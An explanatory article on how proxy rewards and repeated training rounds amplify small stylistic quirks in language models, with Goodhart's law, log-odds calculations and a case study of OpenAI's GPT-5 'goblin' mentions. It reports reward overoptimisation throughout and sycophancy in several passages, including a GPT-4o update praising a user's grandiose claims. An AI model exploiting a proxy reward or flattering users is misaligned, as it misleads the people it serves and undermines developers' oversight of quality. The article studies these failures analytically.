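# How repeated reward training and distillation amplify small quirks of style in language models

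## Proxy rewards, distillation and the training loop

From late 2025 on, successive releases of OpenAI's ChatGPT models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to a training score that was higher for answers with creatures in them. Other quirks can spread in a similar way. Language models get much of their style from training against a score that stands in for a quality that is hard to measure, such as helpfulness or wit. The score is usually also a little higher for some things nobody meant to reward, such as a pet word, a bulleted list or an extra paragraph. One round of training may change a model's habits too little for anyone to notice. But developers often use a model's high-scoring answers to train its successor. The successor then starts with the changed habits, and a similar score can strengthen them further.

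The *intended trait* is the quality the designers want. Training optimises a score, the *proxy reward*, which only partly tracks that trait.

### Goodhart's law

Central bankers ran into this gap in the 1970s. Early in the decade they began trying to control inflation by setting targets for one statistical measure of the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control what it tracks. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, was writing about Britain's troubles after a 1971 change in monetary policy, and he did not intend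 to state a general law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted online, he calls the sentence a throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

A school history exam shows how this happens without any cheating. Before anyone prepares specifically for the exam, pupils who know more history get higher marks, so the marks are a fair guide to who knows history. Then the school starts to judge its teachers by the marks. The teachers drill past papers, timing and the kind of opening paragraph that examiners like, and marks go up. Part of the rise comes from knowing more history and part from better exam technique, which always affected marks but used to vary little between pupils. Technique is also quicker to teach than history, so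 teachers spend much of their effort on it. The exam hasn't changed, but a high mark is now weaker evidence that a pupil knows history. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, makes the general point that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms that go under the one name.

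*Regressional Goodhart* is the simplest. Whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. Write the measure M as the goal G plus an independent error Z. If both follow a normal distribution, the goal one should expect behind a measured value m is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = E[G] + (m - E[M])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied this result to language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the goal has four times the variance of the error, an answer that scores ten points above average has, on average, eight points of real merit and two of error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. The error need not be random, which is the important point for quirks of style. If the score is slightly too high for a particular word,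 selecting on the score favours that word every time.

*Causal Goodhart* arises when a feature correlates with the goal without causing it, and someone optimizes for the feature. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a score based on past judgements may reward length itself, and training against that score then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Creature metaphors plausibly work the same way, since playful writers use them, but adding a goblin to a dull paragraph does not make it less dull.

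In *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range where the proxy tracked the goal. For example, longer answers may have been better up to the longest ones anyone judged, but worse beyond that. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it causes a sharp change rather than a steady discount.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second agent with its own goals, like the people in a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. A verbal quirk can spread through a model without such an agent. Regressional and causal Goodhart are enough to start a quirk and keep it growing, and extremal Goodhart explains how a feature that once accompanied good answers can end up making answers worse.

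### Post-training, step by step

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. At this stage it can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* is everything developers do afterward to make it a good one. Suppose a developer wants a model that explains science playfully.

The first step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. Good examples are slow to write, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. So the developer has the model write two answers to the same question and asks a rater (a person or another language model) to pick one. Many thousands of these choices make up the *preference data*.

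Nobody can keep a rater on hand for every answer in a long training run, so the developer trains a *reward model* to predict the choices. This is typically another language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for each answer. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r is the reward model's score for each answer. Equal scores mean a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. A feature's *uplift* is how much higher a reward scores outputs that contain the feature than comparable outputs without it. If two answers differ only in that one mentions a goblin, and that answer scores 0.1 higher, the goblin's uplift is 0.1. A rater would then pick the goblin answer 52.5% of the time, a preference that few people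 reading through the data would spot.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that surface features influence the reward because truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities are compressed into one score. This compression tends to preserve whatever is easy to detect, such as length, deference or formatting. The hypothesis is consistent with the fact that surface features are easier for a model to produce than better reasoning. Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem, because the score then reflects the judge's own verbal biases. Some training instead rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a unit test for code. A wrong result is less likely to pass such a check, but the wording around the result is left largely unsupervised.

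In the next stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model being trained (the *policy*) writes answers, called *rollouts*, to many prompts. The reward model scores each rollout, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the score covers the whole answer, the update can also make the incidental wording of a high-scoring answer more likely.

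Left to run freely, this process can wander off into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The policy maximises

$$E[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r(x,y) is the proxy reward for answer y to prompt x, the second term measures how far the policy's distribution of answers (π) has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The charge is the *KL penalty*, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler.

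The penalty is badly suited to keeping tics in check. Say the reference model uses some word in one answer out of 10,000, and training raises that to one in 1,000. If nothing else about the answers changes, this tenfold rise adds about 0.0014 nats to the KL divergence, which the penalty is based on. Picking the best of 1,000 sampled answers adds about 6 nats. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a very small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. In their runs, the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings.

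Those runs are also the standard demonstration of *overoptimisation*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of the humans, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised a policy against the small ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. Overoptimisation means optimising past that peak, where the proxy reward still improves but the intended trait no longer does. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of his course on training from human feedback, distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised model has got better at earning the reward, on new prompts as well as old, but the reward measures the wrong thing.

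The developer now has a policy that can produce good answers in any quantity. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the ones that score highest (*best-of-n* or *rejection sampling*), and uses them as example answers for the next model. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of another model or a predecessor is called *distillation*. The next model learns to imitate the whole answer, including the parts that did not contribute to its score. If goblins appear more often in the kept answers than in the full sample, the next model learns the higher rate. If that model then serves as the reference model for its own reinforcement learning, the KL penalty measures drift from a starting point that already has the habit.

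One pass of reward optimisation followed by reuse of the outputs makes a *round*. A released model generation may contain several.

### Three ways back into training

Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution in a footnote as a form of selection in which each generation comes from what survived selection in the previous one. Repeated training is similar, but a model's outputs can return to training in more than one way, and these ways differ in what they pass on and who can block them.

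On the *fine-tuning route*, developers reuse outputs as examples for a model to imitate. This is the distillation described above, which OpenAI names as part of the goblin loop. It passes wording on directly, and it is the easiest route to inspect because the developer has the files and can search them for a word.

On the *reward-model route*, raters compare answers from the current model, and the developer uses their choices to train a new reward model. This can help, because raters who are tired of goblins will mark them down, and the next reward model will too. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining in stages limits the damage from overoptimisation but does not affect regressional Goodhart. However, once a feature appears in nearly every answer, both answers in a pair will usually have it, so the rater's choice carries almost no information about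 whether it should be there.

The *public-text route* runs outside the company. People paste chatbot answers into web pages, product descriptions and novels, and developers collect web text to train later models, including competitors' models. A feature can therefore appear in a model whose makers never rewarded it. This route is the slowest and the hardest to prove, since human writers also pick up words from one another and from chatbots. No single developer can close it, because deleting a dataset or retiring a reward doesn't remove what users have already published.

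The same answer can take all of these routes. For example, a playful explanation of black holes might go into a fine-tuning set in March, appear in a comparison shown to raters in April, and stay on somebody's blog for years.

### Habit, tic and loss of quality

A stylistic feature that becomes more common doesn't necessarily make a model worse. If a model has a habit of opening with a definition, and readers find the definition useful wherever it appears, the habit doesn't need fixing. Lambert defends style on these grounds. He compares open models before and after preference training and finds that the later versions lay out the same facts better, with the definition first and then headings and lists, while the earlier versions gave long, unbroken prose.

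A *tic* is a word, phrase or pattern that recurs more often than the context warrants. Lambert's examples from early chatbots include "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model". Each use may be fine on its own. OpenAI writes, for example, that one "little goblin" in an answer could be "harmless, even charming". The problem is the repetition, which only someone who reads many answers can notice, and a rater sees only two at a time.

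With *loss of quality*, by contrast, the answer itself serves the intended trait less well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it. Lambert cites an exchange in which a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update three days after its release. During reinforcement learning, a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards.

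*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the difference depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, with long tails (rare but enormous errors) favouring harm. A tic on a single word is probably a weak case most of the time, since a stray "goblin" does little harm in a physics explanation. It does much more harm in an answer to someone who has just been diagnosed with cancer, and a tic that keeps spreading will reach such answers too. Average quality scores give poor warning of this, because they can hold steady or even rise as the tic spreads.

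## How a small reward advantage compounds over rounds

Under a few simplifying assumptions, the growth of a tic depends on how often the model already uses it, how much it raises the reward, and how strongly training penalizes drift (β). While the tic is rare, its rate grows by about the same factor each round.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Take a single prompt x and leave it out of the notation. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL charge has an exact formula:

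$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof. For any policy π, the objective can be rewritten as

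$$E_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π\* itself. (Several papers in this field, including that one, use β for the reciprocal of the β here.)

Now suppose a tic adds δ to the reward of any answer that contains it, and that answers with the tic score the same as other answers in every other respect. Let p be the share of answers with the tic before training and p′ the share after. The rest of the reward then affects both groups equally and cancels, leaving

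$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

Training raises the log-odds of the tic by δ/β, where δ is the reward uplift and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Its odds therefore grow by a factor of e^(δ/β). With a goblin uplift of 0.1, raters are nearly indifferent to goblins. But if β is also 0.1, the odds grow about 2.7-fold, because the change depends on the ratio of the uplift to the penalty strength.

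### Repeating the round

The effect of a second round depends on the reference model. If the developer optimises again with the same reward and the original reference model, the best policy doesn't change, because the formula for π\* depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, not on where training starts. If the latest policy becomes the new reference model, the odds multiply again. The table shows both cases for δ/β = 1 and a tic that starts in 0.1% of answers.

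| Rounds | Original reference model kept | Reference model reset each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0.27% | 13% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 96% |

The reward advantage is the same in every round, but the first three rounds raise the tic's frequency by about two percentage points, while rounds six and seven together raise it by almost forty. A tic can therefore become much more common from one release to the next without any change in the training.

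Resetting the reference model also greatly reduces the KL penalty on the drift. If the tic's rate rose from 0.1% to 52% in one step, that change alone would add about 2.9 nats to the KL divergence. The seven steps add up to about 0.28 nats, because each step's drift is measured only from the previous model.

After n rounds with resets, the policy is

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{n r(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/n)}$$

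A single round with β divided by n would produce the same result. For example, seven rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β ≈ 0.014. A developer who considers such a weak penalty reckless could still reach this outcome through seven rounds that each look cautious.

The same thing can happen without anyone running reinforcement learning. Image generators such as Midjourney offer a user four pictures, the user picks one, and the picks end up in datasets for later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled the user's pick as a choice among K candidates, using the Bradley–Terry rule extended to more than two options. The next model is trained to imitate the picks, without using the scores. They proved that as K grows very large, t rounds become equivalent to one reinforcement-learning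 run with β = 1/t. They also proved that if the process continues on picks alone, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could produce. If a tic raises the score at all and is unrelated to everything else in the score, all of those outputs contain it.

Such picks raise a tic's rate much less per round than reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. With four otherwise equal candidates and an uplift of 0.1, a rare tic's rate grows by about 8% a round and takes nine or ten rounds to double. With K candidates, no output's probability can rise more than K-fold in a round, so a small K limits the speed of growth whatever the uplift.

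### Selecting outputs for fine-tuning

When a developer filters outputs for a fine-tuning set, the calculation needs only the rates at which the filter keeps answers with and without the tic, not rewards. Suppose it keeps 30% of answers with the tic and 20% of the others. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 have the tic. The filter keeps 30 of those and 19,980 of the rest, so the tic's share of the new training set is 0.15%. Its odds have grown 1.5-fold, the ratio of the two keep rates. If each new model copies its training set faithfully, the same filter will raise the odds 1.5-fold every round, and the tic will reach about 5.5% of answers after ten rounds and about half after seventeen. A stricter filter that kept 3% and 2% would have the same effect on the tic's share.

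Fine-tuning sets usually contain other material too. Let a fraction m of the set be human text in which the tic still has its original rate, p₀. While the tic is rare, the next rate is approximately

$$p_{t+1} \approx m\,p_0 + (1-m)\times 1.5\,p_t$$

Selection multiplies the tic by 1.5, and the human text dilutes the result by 1 − m. If (1 − m) × 1.5 is below 1, the rate settles at a low level, which requires m to be more than one third. The level is

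$$p^* \approx \frac{m\,p_0}{1-1.5\,(1-m)}$$

If half the training text is human-written, the tic levels off at twice its original rate. At 40% human text, it levels off at four times the original rate, and this level rises steeply as the human share falls toward one third. Below one third, the tic grows until it is common, but the human text still keeps it from appearing in every answer. With 20% human text, it levels off at about 40% of answers.

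The larger the reward advantage, the more human text is needed to limit the quirk. If the odds grow 2.7-fold a round, as in the table, m must exceed 63%. Ferbach and colleagues proved a condition of the same form for the whole distribution of outputs. If (1 − m)K is below 1, their model stays within a fixed distance of its reference data. With four candidates, reference data must make up more than three quarters of the mix. This is far more than a weak tic requires, because the theorem covers any feature that selection could favour. Ferbach and colleagues also showed that the average reward still rises when reference data are mixed in, so dilution doesn't cancel the improvement the developer wanted.

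The calculation assumes that the human text stays free of model output. If that text comes from recent web pages, p₀ rises as the tic becomes more common. Dilution can also fail when someone deliberately manipulates the picks. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), experiments with an image generator suggested that a limited amount of real data does not protect a model against such manipulation.

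### Features that accompany a rewarded style

So far the tic has had an uplift of its own. Many features become more common only because they occur in answers that score well for another reason. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, covers both cases. Give each answer a fitness w, which is e^(r/β) in reinforcement learning and the chance of passing the filter in selection. Let T be 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest. If the next model copies faithfully, the feature's rate changes by

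$$\Delta p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,w)}{E[w]}$$

A feature increases whenever it correlates with fitness, whatever the reason. The full Price equation has a second term for changes introduced in copying. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the version for reinforcement learning without referring to Price.

How far a quirk can spread depends on why it earns more reward. Suppose 5% of answers are playful, goblins appear in 2% of the playful answers and in no others, and the reward favours playfulness but does not depend on goblins. Goblins again start at 0.1% of answers. If δ/β = 1 for playfulness, the goblin rate is 0.25% after one round, 1.0% after three, 1.8% after five and just under 2.0% after seven. It cannot exceed 2%, because that is the goblin rate within playful answers, and the reward does not change it. In the Price equation, the covariance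 shrinks to zero as nearly all answers become playful, because less variation in playfulness is left to select on.

If goblins have their own uplift, their rate has no such cap and reaches 52% in the same seven rounds. After the first round, though, the rates in the two cases are 0.25% and 0.27%, too close for any ordinary test to tell apart. Counting goblins only among playful answers can separate the cases early. If that rate is stable, goblins are just accompanying playfulness, and if it rises, the score favours goblins themselves.

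One case can turn into the other. If the playful answers that raters preferred often mention goblins, the reward model may learn to score the word itself as a sign of playfulness. Mentioning goblins then raises the reward on its own, so the cap no longer applies, even though the raters only wanted playful answers.

Ferbach and colleagues observed an unrewarded trait spreading alongside a rewarded one in a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes. In each round the model produced 50,000 images, and a simulated selection step kept 2,500 of them for retraining. The reward was a classifier's confidence in the label it assigned, regardless of class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew increasingly unequal over the rounds. When real images received two thirds of the weight in retraining, the shares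 stayed roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before levelling off.

The evidence on language models concerns a different feature, agreement with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection then increased agreement on those prompts as n grew, and reduced it on the prompts where correction scored higher. They had measured the reward gap on replies from a different model, so this is a fair test of whether the gap predicts the direction of change. The experiment supports the formula for a single round of selection but doesn't test compounding.

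A feature can spread even if the answers containing it score below average, as long as a few of them score extremely well. This is because exponential weighting gives most of the influence to the highest-scoring answers, and more so as β gets smaller. Comparing average rewards with and without a feature is therefore a reasonable guide to one gentle round but a worse guide to ten, since ten gentle rounds amount to one harsh round.

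### What happens to quality

The intended trait also has an uplift, usually a much larger one than any tic, so early rounds tend to make the model better. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022 describe how long this lasts. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. True quality, as judged by their large reward model, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

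Here a is the initial benefit and b is the rate at which overoptimisation erodes it, with separate values for each method. Quality peaks at d = a/2b for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it on a run up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, but increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the distance at which quality peaked.

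In the log-odds model, KL divergence from the original model grows at first with the square of the number of rounds, so d grows in proportion to the rounds. If the reward stays fixed, each round moves the model about the same distance along the curve. But the KL figure that a developer monitors goes back to zero whenever the reference model is reset, and so gives no hint of how close the peak is. (Retraining the reward model in k stages would raise final quality by b·d·log k, by Gao and colleagues' calculation, if a and b stay constant and the distances add up.)

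*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models, and models held to a tighter KL budget, relied more heavily on simple features such as length, which is a concern for anyone depending on small steps. More preference data helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best achievable gain in quality grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both for best-of-n and for the exponential formula used here.

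*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows the rise and fall in an example with only three possible answers. The proxy reward is 60% acceptability, the probability that an answer is truly acceptable, and 40% a spurious feature.

| Answer | Starting share | Acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
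| Poor, but strong on the spurious feature | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward initially looks sound because it correlates positively with acceptability across the model's answers, and the poor answer is too rare to reverse the correlation. Gans shows that as β shrinks in a single round, the model eventually gives only the poor answer, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

Repeated rounds are equivalent to a smaller β, so moderate training eventually reaches the same result. At β = 0.1 with a reset each round, acceptability rises to 0.82 after one round and peaks at 0.86 after three. It then declines, and from round 13 on it is below its starting value. The early gains come from the middling answer becoming less common. They hide the growth of the poor answer, which has already risen from 2% to 7% of outputs when acceptability peaks. The proxy reward rises in every round, including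 those in which acceptability falls.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula describes a perfect optimiser, which real training only approximates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The difference matters most for rare tics. If a word appears in one answer out of 100,000 and a run produces 20,000 rollouts, the run will probably never sample the word, so the word's reward advantage will have no effect. Chance therefore strongly affects which rare quirks begin to spread, as it does with rare mutations.

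A tic's uplift also varies by prompt. Mentioning a goblin might raise the reward a lot in a bedtime story and lower it in an answer to a tax question. If each prompt followed its own equation, the tic would come to appear in nearly all stories and disappear from tax advice, and its overall rate would level off at the share of prompts that favour it. But a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit learned on stories can spread to tax advice, which the formula doesn't account for.

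The reset is also not always complete. A developer may build a new release on a freshly pretrained model, which then picks up the old habits only from reused outputs and from earlier model text on the web. The rest of the fine-tuning set dilutes those habits, as the human text does in the dilution calculation. If the developer instead continued from the previous policy and also reused its outputs, the release would be much closer to the fast column of the table.

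The assumption of constant uplift is the one most likely to fail over many rounds. If raters tire of a word, a retrained reward model could make its uplift negative. Tastes could also change as the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses that situation mathematically and identifies drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity as the risks.

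A developer who has measured a tic in several successive models, as OpenAI did with goblins, can check whether it is compounding steadily by converting the rates to log-odds. If the uplift and β stay constant and every reset is full, the log-odds rise by the same amount each round. Shrinking increases suggest dilution, a cap or tired raters. Growing increases mean that training favors the tic more strongly than before, or that there were more rounds between two releases than the developer counted.

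## Goblin and gremlin mentions in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its models came to mention goblins and what it had done about it. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't check the underlying data. But the account describes several separate comparisons, which support some of its claims much better than others.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

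After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking it for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier.

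Both figures are relative increases. "Goblin" had become 2.75 times as common, but its starting rate could have been one response in a million or one in a thousand. For a rare word, this is a shift of about 1 in log-odds. The figure covers all of ChatGPT, so it reflects changes in how people used the product as well as changes in the model. OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time and looked into the matter again only some months later, although eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* describes "a massive spike" that "quickly became impossible to ignore".

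By then OpenAI had released several more models, the latest being GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and the mentions of goblins and gremlins had become hard to miss. Oks (2026), in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, collected some of the phrases that users ran into. The models called contractual liabilities "legal goblins" and described debugging as a hunt for "chaos goblins". One programmer counted more than twenty unprompted mentions of goblins in a single session. People share sessions like that because they are extreme, so these examples don't show how often an ordinary user saw such phrases.

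The second investigation found that creature language was especially common in ChatGPT's responses to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality option. Choosing a personality changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before the user's messages. The Nerdy prompt included instructions to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language.

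OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. GPT-5.5, released in April, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI employees noticed the habit immediately when they tried the model in Codex, the company's coding agent, and users noticed it too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes one user who wrote that the model couldn't stop calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked about the habit by posting a screenshot of a request to start training GPT-6 with "Extra goblins".

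### Two thirds of the goblins in one personality

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Per response, it therefore used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT did:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The same figures give a rough idea of how common goblin mentions could have been outside Nerdy responses. If every Nerdy response had contained exactly one mention, other responses would have contained about 1.3 per 100. The actual rate was probably lower, unless Nerdy responses averaged more than one mention each.

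OpenAI treats the concentration as evidence against the theory that goblins had become fashionable online and the models had picked them up from web text. The company argues that the word should then have spread more evenly. One version of the theory traced the habit to the programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on AI and had nicknamed GPT-5 his "Research Goblin" in 2025. However, some users had apparently been noticing goblins since that April, months before he used the name.

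One weakness in OpenAI's argument is that a word learned from the web would also appear most often under a prompt that encourages whimsy. Users also chose the Nerdy setting themselves, so they may already have been asking more questions about games and fantasy. A 78-fold gap is very large to result from a difference in questions, but it isn't enough to tell whether the prompt brought out a habit the model already had or training under the prompt created it.

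The drop in mentions after mid-March also does not show whether training was responsible. If all the Nerdy users had switched to ordinary ChatGPT and seen goblins mentioned at its usual rate, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model. OpenAI had to look at the rewards to find out whether training played a role.

### What the reward audit compared

OpenAI used Codex to compare outputs that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. For the same task, it compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that contained neither. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

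Comparing outputs for the same task is a good design. Otherwise, outputs that mention goblins might have scored higher merely because goblins appear in bedtime stories and bedtime stories score well.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the creature outputs scored higher on average, not the share of comparisons they won or the amount by which their scores rose. If the goblin outputs in a dataset win four comparisons out of ten by 1 point and lose the other six by 0.2, their average uplift is +0.28, even though they lost most of the comparisons. A dataset with an uplift of 0.01 also counts as much as one with an uplift of 2. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the figure correctly. Oks instead writes that including the word raised the score "in 76 percent of cases". He also says that human raters gave the scores, but OpenAI writes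 only that "we" gave high rewards and doesn't specify whether people, a reward model or an AI judge produced them.

The 76.2% result is unlikely to be luck, provided that the datasets are fairly independent and OpenAI didn't screen a very large number of rewards before it found this one. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, a share this high would be even less likely.

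A count of datasets doesn't measure the size of the uplift, so it can't show how fast the tic should have grown. The only indication of the size is OpenAI's remark that it had given "particularly high rewards" to metaphors with creatures.

### The word or the style around it

Two outputs for the same task can differ in much more than one word. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Suppose the reward gives one point to a playful output and zero to a plain one, whether or not it mentions goblins. If 90% of the goblin outputs are playful and only 30% of the others are, the goblin outputs will average 0.9 points and the others 0.3. An audit would then record an uplift of 0.6 for the word "goblin", although the word itself has no effect on the reward.

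OpenAI's short description suggests that the audit did not control for playfulness. If so, the audit can't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the playful style around it. OpenAI may have run further checks that it didn't publish.

Changing only the word "goblin" and scoring both versions would show whether the word itself raises the reward. For example, a playful explanation in which "a little goblin" is eating the computer's memory could be edited to say "a little leak". If the score falls, the word was raising the reward. Trying "a little otter" as well would show whether any creature has the same effect. Some of the edited sentences will read badly and lose points for that reason, so the test should also include adding goblins to outputs that had none.

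OpenAI found that use of "goblin" rose by a much larger proportion than use of "gremlin" after GPT-5.1. If both words had appeared only as part of playful writing, and each had kept a constant share of it, they should have risen by roughly the same proportion. The difference suggests that "goblin" had some extra advantage, but this is weak evidence because people also use "gremlin" to mean a mysterious fault in a machine. If such ordinary uses made up a larger share of the starting count for "gremlin" than for "goblin", they would have diluted its rise.

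Later, while investigating GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A reward for creature metaphors would better explain this range than a reward for the word "goblin" alone, but the model might also have generalised by itself from goblins to other comic animals.

How to fix the problem depends on whether the score favoured creature words themselves or only playfulness. If it favoured creature words, a corrected score could remove the goblins and keep the playfulness. If it favoured only playfulness, banning creature words would address just one example of the problem, because any new reward for playfulness could make some other word more common in the same way.

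It is also unclear why the reward favoured these outputs, since OpenAI traced the goblins back to the reward but did not explain its scores. Oks presumes that goblins simply came across as playful and nerdy, which seems likely enough.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet a third of the goblin mentions came from the rest of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.5 also tended to mention goblins without any Nerdy setting. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the prompt, to see whether the style was transferring. As the rate rose under the prompt, the rate without it rose by nearly the same proportion.

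If the rate of goblin and gremlin mentions rose from 1% to 3% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it, both rates would triple, but the absolute increase would be a hundred times larger under the prompt. On the log-odds scale, training would have moved both rates by about the same amount, as if the reward had applied with or without the prompt.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's account that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, because it follows the same training over time and doesn't depend on which users chose which personality. But it lacks a control. Another reward in the same training, perhaps one for a friendly tone, might also have favoured goblins and raised mentions in both conditions without any transfer from Nerdy. The audit makes this less likely, since the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out. A training run without that reward would be much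 more convincing, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The company writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

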